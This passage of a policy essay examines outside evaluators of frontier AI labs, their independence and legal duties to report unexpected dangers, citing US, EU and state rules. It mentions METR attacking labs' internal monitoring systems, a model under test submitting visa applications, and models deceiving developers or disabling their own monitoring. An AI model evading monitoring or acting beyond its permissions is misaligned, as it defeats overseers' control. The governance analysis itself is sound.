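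METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat. It also said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and the public. METR made some progress on this in the November assessment by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence and describing every redaction important to its conclusions.

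### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

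The comparison with bank supervisors is also weak, as Gyges points out. A supervisor works for a regulator and stays whether or not the bank likes it, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

The evaluators' best answer is their published work. In May 2026 METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR had "significant issues" with the analysis and thought a staff survey cited in the report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. According to METR's *Updates*, its staff had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, with an employee of Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities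 in both.

This is good evidence that METR will criticise its hosts on subjects they have asked it to examine, but weaker evidence that it will raise unwelcome subjects nobody asked about. A company that invites an attack on its monitoring system expects to hear about weaknesses and gets some credit for asking.

Money is less of a problem here than in most of the earlier cases. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI took a fee, so unlike TÜV SÜD's engineers, they didn't have to worry about losing next year's payment. But the risk of losing access can have much the same effect. A group that studies advanced AI needs access to it, and only a few companies can provide that. And unlike the factories in the Gujarat experiment, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. OpenAI also has to approve the individual Transluce staff. It can screen them for security, confidentiality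 and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but this also gives it some influence over who does the evaluation.

Goodfire's assessments, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, though a company has reasons to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

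Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, proposed a safeguard other than formal independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether an investigation was any good. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra conceded that redactions make perfect transparency impossible.

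The November assessment partly fails Cotra's own test, because outsiders could not see most of what METR found most informative. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in comments that EconoTimes reported that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of documents they are not allowed to read. A second team inside the company could, and Anthropic has said it is working with other evaluators, but a team that Anthropic also chose would only partly answer Gyges.

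Cotra also doubted that "auditing" is the right word for this work yet. Developers' safety claims are too vague to verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, the field most needs investigators who form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. If Cotra is right, most of the serious dangers in AI fall outside any clause, and an evaluator who sticks closely to an agreed list of questions will miss many of them.

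### When the danger is outside the agreed questions

Transluce's published terms include no rule on what its staff should do if they notice a serious danger unrelated to the alignment tests they came to review. Suppose one of them is reading an internal-only model's transcripts for signs of deception. The transcripts show none, but in one of them the model works out how to break into a type of controller that many power companies use.

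The evaluator can tell OpenAI the same day, and nothing in the published terms discourages this. OpenAI can restrict the model, check whether the method works and warn the manufacturer, so it is the right place to start. If the contact at OpenAI dismisses the problem, Transluce could take it to the Safety and Security Committee. Under the terms, that route is mainly for settling disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions, but Transluce can also raise "concerns" with the Committee, and a cautious reader would take that word broadly.

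The evaluator should not wait for the final report. The Committee will receive it at the end of the pilot, which may be weeks away, and a report on the quality of alignment tests might not mention power stations.

The other agreements would treat the same discovery somewhat differently. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers failures that the company's tests may have missed, so misbehaviour that nobody expected is within scope if it occurs in the chosen training run. A dangerous skill that the model has never misused is less clearly covered. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, so it could tell readers that a subject needs attention, but its four claims are all about models subverting their developers. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who would probably learn about the controller quickly, though the public might never be told.

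At Anthropic, METR's broader access and its right to publish without a veto give it the most room to flag harms that the standard doesn't cover. METR could publish a conclusion such as "this model can attack critical infrastructure" and leave out the method. Anthropic could ask for redactions, but a warning that general would not help a rival or an attacker much. Amodei's proposal also included reporting incidents, though the passage did not specify who would receive the reports.

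The evaluators' own rules also make flagging somewhat harder. Under METR's confidentiality policy, as METR described it in February 2026, staff are not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved may have information about a non-public model, and they refer to it only by a codename. These precautions are sensible, because developers would share little with an organisation that leaked. But an alignment researcher who finds the controller attack probably needs a second opinion from someone who understands power systems, and that person is unlikely to be on the project.

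Secrecy about the details is more justified here than it was at the melon shed. Telling shoppers about the untreated water would have helped them protect themselves without helping anyone contaminate a melon. Publishing the controller attack could help criminals before the power companies had time to respond. The evaluator therefore needs a contact outside OpenAI whom it can warn without telling the public, such as the manufacturer or a government cybersecurity agency. Transluce's published terms mention no such contact, so the power companies would probably keep using the controller unless OpenAI passed on the warning or let Transluce do so.

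## Rules and proposals for a duty on AI auditors

Transluce's terms do not give AI evaluators an outside contact, but a law could, as Section 10A does for American financial auditors. The main AI rules are a voluntary accord in Washington, the EU's AI Act, and statutes in California and New York. None of them requires outside evaluators to warn a government about a danger they come across. The legal duties to report fall on developers and mostly begin after someone has been harmed.

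| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What triggers a report | Whistleblower protection for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal teams, internal and external auditors | A committee of the company's own board | Findings on whether safety controls work | None, because the Accord is not law |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Yes, for reporting breaches of EU law |
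| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | No, only for certain employees |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | None of its own, but state labour law covers some individual contractors |

### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

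1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The risks to watch include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

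Someone on the board is therefore sure to read the external auditor's findings, an assurance DiIorio did not have at the melon shed. But the list of recipients includes no regulator, and the auditor examines the company's controls rather than the model's abilities.

An auditor could still use the third layer to raise a danger that nobody had listed. If the controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities, and the auditor happens to find a serious capability that they missed, that is evidence that the controls don't work. This argument is much weaker if the company has hired the auditor to check only its cyber controls. Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

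Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. Still, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly complains that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. If a narrow scope leaves out major risks, customers may mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai also wants evaluators to be free to report unfavourable findings.

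The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the companies' deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

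The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards exist. The first contracts will have to define the work without those standards, so their wording will matter a lot. A sentence requiring the auditor to report any serious danger directly to the board committee, whether or not it is within the audit's scope, would place almost no burden on the companies.

Breaking these promises carries no legal penalty. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

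In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, separately told AI labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The instruction was prompted by an episode at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications, as a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. An outside evaluator who saw something similar could tell the lab and expect the lab to report it. But because the instruction went to the labs, an evaluator whose warning the lab ignored could not cite it as an order to take the warning beyond the lab.

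### What developers must report under the statutes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident is one that has led, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A dangerous ability that an evaluator sees in a test has not yet led to any of these harms, so it isn't a serious incident.

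The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines for a first report run from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It also does more about unexpected findings than the American rules, in three ways:

- Signatories must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, and must normally bring in independent outside evaluators.
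- They send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports by those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.
- They promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators who test a released model in good faith and follow certain conditions. A developer can usually delay publication of such findings by no more than 30 business days, or longer if publishing would materially increase the risk.

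So an evaluator can write an unlisted danger into the report without breaking confidence and have a reasonable chance that a regulator will read it. The weak points are the confidentiality exception and developers' freedom to decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

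- somebody steals or tampers with a model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last kind of incident can arise before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. But if an evaluator testing cyber skills happens to see the model disabling its own monitoring, that may well be an incident, and the developer would then have to report it. It is unusual for a legal duty to depend on a finding being unexpected.

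SB 53 also directs the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator can presumably use it, but it covers only incidents, not worrying model abilities, and using it does not release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. California could help with the first problem by issuing guidance. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how the state implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

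New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report. Neither state requires developers to notify the government simply because a test went badly, though their published risk assessments may have to reflect the result.

### Whistleblower protection for people on the outside

An employee who warns a regulator mainly fears dismissal. A developer can't dismiss an outside evaluator's staff, but it can end their access, cancel the contract or sue. A rule against retaliation by one's employer doesn't prevent any of these actions.

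SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That would cover many dangers that no checklist mentions. An earlier draft of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final version left them out, which also excluded outside evaluators.

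The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law protects people who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and since 2022 it has counted individual independent contractors as employees. That law might protect a biologist whom a developer hires for a month of testing, but it would not cover an organisation such as METR, whose staff would have trouble showing that the developer employed them.

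European law goes furthest in protecting evaluators. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and contractors' staff. It also protects the organisation they work for, and early cancellation of a contract counts as retaliation. But the evaluator must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law, and a dangerous ability alone does not break the law. A developer that knows about the ability and does nothing to assess or reduce the risk may be in breach, so the protection probably begins only after the developer has dismissed the evaluator's warning. It is also unclear how much the directive would help a Californian evaluator in a dispute with a Californian company.

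### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

The fullest proposal for a profession of AI auditors is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards.

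They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies fairly heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the suggested minimum for advanced developers |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
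| 3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at a higher level will see more and so find more unexpected problems, but the level doesn't determine whom the auditor tells about them. A level 4 audit that ended in a confidential report to a complacent board would protect the public less than a level 1 audit that a regulator read.

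Several of the paper's other ideas bear more directly on unlisted dangers. Auditors would be free to adjust the scope "as issues emerge" and to define their own criteria as well as checking those the company selected. They would judge companies against industry best practice as well as regulations, across misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few serious dangers would fall outside such a broad remit. Boards and executives would receive the full report. Regulators would receive it "in some cases", and who decides which cases is crucial for dealing with unlisted dangers.

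Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, the American overseer of financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Those standards would be the natural place for a duty to flag unexpected dangers. But such a body could be slow to update them, as the auditors the PCAOB oversees still work under a 1988 standard on illegal acts.

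The same proposal includes safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice. The condition is meant to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would answer for careless work. But if best practice meant sticking to the agreed scope, an auditor who followed up a suspicion about something else would lose the protection. To prevent this, best practice would have to include reporting what auditors come across by accident.

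### Evaluators' own conditions and early-warning schemes

Evaluators have tried to improve their position without waiting for legislation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency. A common minimum makes it harder for a developer to shop around for an evaluator who will accept a gag clause. When an evaluator finds something unexpected, the standard helps by protecting its freedom to report it. But a private standard can't create a legal duty or override a confidentiality agreement that an evaluator has signed anyway.

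Apollo Research plans to list the questions it could not assess. Such a list is useful when Apollo has a vague worry about a neighbouring area, but it is a poor substitute for a warning when Apollo has seen something specific.

Early-warning schemes are the only proposals built mainly around discoveries of this kind. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted a system that software companies use for security flaws. It works in three steps:

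1. A "finder", who may be a developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. Reporting may be voluntary or compulsory.
2. The coordinator sorts the reports and decides which ones matter.
3. It passes those to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can investigate further and prepare a response.

In the controller example, the evaluator would be the finder and the manufacturer would be one of the defenders. The evaluator wouldn't need to know which company makes the controller or whom to call there.

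The analogy with software has limits. A software company can usually patch a flaw and send out the fix, whereas a model's skill at biology or hacking may be hard to remove without damaging the skills its users pay for. If the model's weights are already public, nobody can recall them, so the warning helps only those who can strengthen their defences in time.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) made a related proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It covers flaws in AI systems generally and includes standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a centre that distributes reports to every affected developer. They point out that flaws often carry over from one company's model to another's, which is a good reason not to leave disclosure to the company that hosts the evaluator. If one leading model can attack the controller, rival models may be able to do the same within a few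 months.

### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

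A government evaluator who notices an unlisted danger already works for the authority that can act on it, so the problem of whom to tell mostly disappears. But government evaluation replaces the fee-paying client with an employer that has other interests, including keeping the country's AI industry ahead. Under the other two bills, the answer would depend on whether the verification organisation must pass on everything serious it finds or only its verdict on the listed tests.

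The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), covers independent verification and whistleblower protections in the same subtitle, which is sensible because the people who verify need the protection. None of this is law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed.

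### Arguments for and against a duty

The best reason for a duty is that checklists for AI go out of date quickly. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. ASTM's property standard omitted PFAS for less than three years. Chemicals in the ground don't change while a committee deliberates, but AI developers release many generations of models in three years.

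The evaluator may also be the only outsider who can see the danger. Doctors noticed PIP's ruptured implants, and health officials traced the listeria to the melons, though both discoveries came after people had suffered. But when a company uses a model only internally, no outsiders see it except the few evaluators the company lets in. If they keep quiet, other outsiders may not learn of the danger until it causes harm.

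A duty to report would also spare evaluators the awkward position of accountants under the IESBA code, which allows them to report but doesn't require it. And if every evaluator has the same duty, a developer gains nothing by looking for one that would keep quiet.

One objection to such a duty is that the science is unsettled. There is no agreed method for deciding when a model's help with a weapon becomes dangerous, whereas a civil engineer can calculate that a beam is too weak. Two competent evaluators can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it offers more help than a library book would. A duty to report "dangerous capabilities" would therefore be unclear in borderline cases, and nervous evaluators would report everything. The remedy, which also works for odd payments in company accounts, is to require specific evidence of severe harm and have the evaluator say how strong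 that evidence is.

The worry about access is more serious while access remains voluntary, as it was when Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators. If evaluators had to report every surprise to the federal government, a developer might offer them fewer transcripts, shorter visits and no informal conversations, and they would discover less. The objection becomes much weaker once a law requires outside evaluation, because a developer could then no longer keep evaluators out. So it is largely about the order of reforms, since a duty to report could easily make things worse if it came before a duty to let evaluators in.

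Some people object that disclosure helps attackers, but that hardly applies to a confidential call to the developer or to a security agency.

Liability could also drive evaluators away. Many are small non-profits, unlike TÜV Rheinland, and one lawsuit from a large developer could close them. If they faced prison for failing to report, as South African auditors do, many sensible people would find other work. A duty would deter far fewer if it covered only what the evaluator actually noticed, carried no penalty for an honest misjudgement, and gave immunity for good-faith reports. But evaluators could then avoid trouble by reading fewer transcripts, so someone would have to check occasionally that they were still looking for harms. The court in *Ebbers* addressed the same problem with its instruction on deliberate avoidance.

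### Reporting in confidence to the government

A confidential report to a government body keeps sensitive details from attackers and trade secrets from the developer's rivals, while still letting an official with a security clearance compare it with other reports. In financial regulation, the SEC has kept Section 10A reports confidential for decades.

The most obvious American recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 already lets the government vet the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release if the developer volunteers, according to Newsday (2026).

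Secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whether anyone acted on a warning. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected to the confidentiality of the federal review process and urged the president to publish the framework. A government can publish the rules, the number of reports and what became of them while keeping each report's contents secret. For example, GAO's count of 29 Section 10A reports let outsiders see how rarely auditors used the system.

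Cyber capabilities pose a harder problem because intelligence agencies collect ways of breaking into computers, and some officials may prefer to use a new one than to warn the manufacturer. An evaluator who reports the controller attack to the government can't be sure that the power companies will hear about it. A civilian recipient with a duty to pass on warnings would help, though an intelligence agency might still block them.

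The recipient also needs people competent enough to tell in a day or two whether a report is worth a week's work. An office with three specialists and 400 reports would have the same problem as the part-time audit committee with 200 warnings about odd payments.

### An invented case: a cyber test that turns up biology

A developer hires an evaluation company for six weeks to measure how well an unreleased model can break into networks. The developer supplies a version that refuses fewer requests than the public one will, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. One practice target is the network of a fictitious laboratory. While searching the laboratory's files, the model gives unprompted advice on the work described there, and some of it looks to the tester like help with a biological weapon. The tester is a security specialist with no training in biology beyond school, and the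 model is due for release in three weeks.

Telling the developer doesn't breach the audit contract. Showing the transcript to an outside biologist or telling a government probably does, unless the contract allows it. The auditing company should ask for permission to consult a specialist, and should have had that permission written into the contract from the start.

**Law.** No rule in the table obliges the evaluator to report, and the developer has no incident to report, since nobody has suffered harm and the model deceived no one. But the subject is well within the developer's duties. SB 53 lists expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, and signatories of the EU code must always assess chemical and biological risks. As with the wiring in NSPE's apartment case, a danger outside the evaluator's scope is someone else's responsibility.

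**Certainty.** The tester's alarm is weak evidence on its own. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models in such tests have a dangerous ability that the developer has overlooked. The tester finds worrying transcripts for 18 of these and for 196 of the 980 harmless models, because ordinary biology can look sinister to a layperson. Only about 8% of the 214 alarms are correct. If a specialist who is right nine times out of ten then reads the transcripts, they will confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and about 20 of the 196 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is correct almost half the time. The numbers are invented, but a quick expert opinion can make an alarm that much more reliable.

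The auditor should report the concern to the developer first. The developer may already know, because Anthropic and OpenAI have had special biological safeguards on leading models since 2025. The auditor should ask whether the version the public will get behaves the same way. If the developer tests this and shows that its safeguards block the advice, the auditor can stop there. If the developer refuses to check, the auditor should go to the board committee, and then to CAISI. Going to the press with an 8% suspicion would be reckless, and even at 45% it would show people who might misuse the advice where to look for it.

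The evaluator should tell the developer in writing the same day. A specialist needs perhaps two or three days, which leaves more than two weeks to escalate. A confidential report to the government is far more useful before the release than after it, when millions of people may have access. If the model were already public, or somebody seemed to be using it for this purpose, the evaluator should not wait for the specialist. The evaluator should report an apparent plot to the police.

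The evaluator should also state in its final report that it observed a possible concern outside the scope, that it isn't qualified to assess it and that it informed the developer on a given date. An evaluator that wrote only that the model "poses no unusual risk" in a report on cyber skills would be in a similar position to Continental's accountants.

### Who could sue the evaluator

The possible claims look quite different if the evaluator reports a concern to CAISI and turns out to be wrong than if the evaluator stays silent about a concern that turns out to be right.

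| Claimant | Complaint | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The evaluator disclosed confidential information or trade secrets | A court may refuse to enforce secrecy about a grave public danger |
| Developer | The evaluator made a false and damaging accusation | A careful, honest report to an authority often has some legal protection |
| Developer | The evaluator noticed the danger and never mentioned it | The contract covered only cyber skills |
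| Investors or customers | They relied on a reassuring published report | *Ultramares* and *Caparo* limit duties to outsiders |
| Victims of an attack | A warning would have prevented their injuries | The evaluator had no contract with them, and a criminal caused the harm |

For the first and most ordinary claim, a signed confidentiality agreement and a copy of the email to CAISI give the developer most of the evidence it needs. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection to individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a frightening but lawful ability may get no protection. American courts have sometimes declined to enforce agreements that would conceal crimes or dangers to the public, but an evaluator relying on those rulings would not know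 how a judge would apply them to a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

The victims' claim would need new law, or at least a broad reading of existing law. They could cite the rule that let consumers' claims proceed against PrimusLabs, under which a firm that performs a safety service for a client may owe a duty of care to the people the service protects. The evaluator would reply that its service was a cyber test. The victims could also cite *Tarasoff* and the Californian opinion on engineers, under which the evaluator would have to warn people in imminent danger. But a biological weapon could harm anyone, and *Thompson* left room for a duty to warn only an identifiable group. A claim that the evaluator should have told the authorities avoids this difficulty, but the victims would still have to show why the evaluator owed them a duty.

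No court appears to have ruled on either kind of claim against an AI evaluator. A cautious lawyer asked about the biology transcripts would therefore worry more about a familiar contract claim from a rich developer if the evaluator spoke to outsiders than about a speculative claim from strangers if it didn't. The lawyer would probably advise the evaluator to tell only the developer, in writing.
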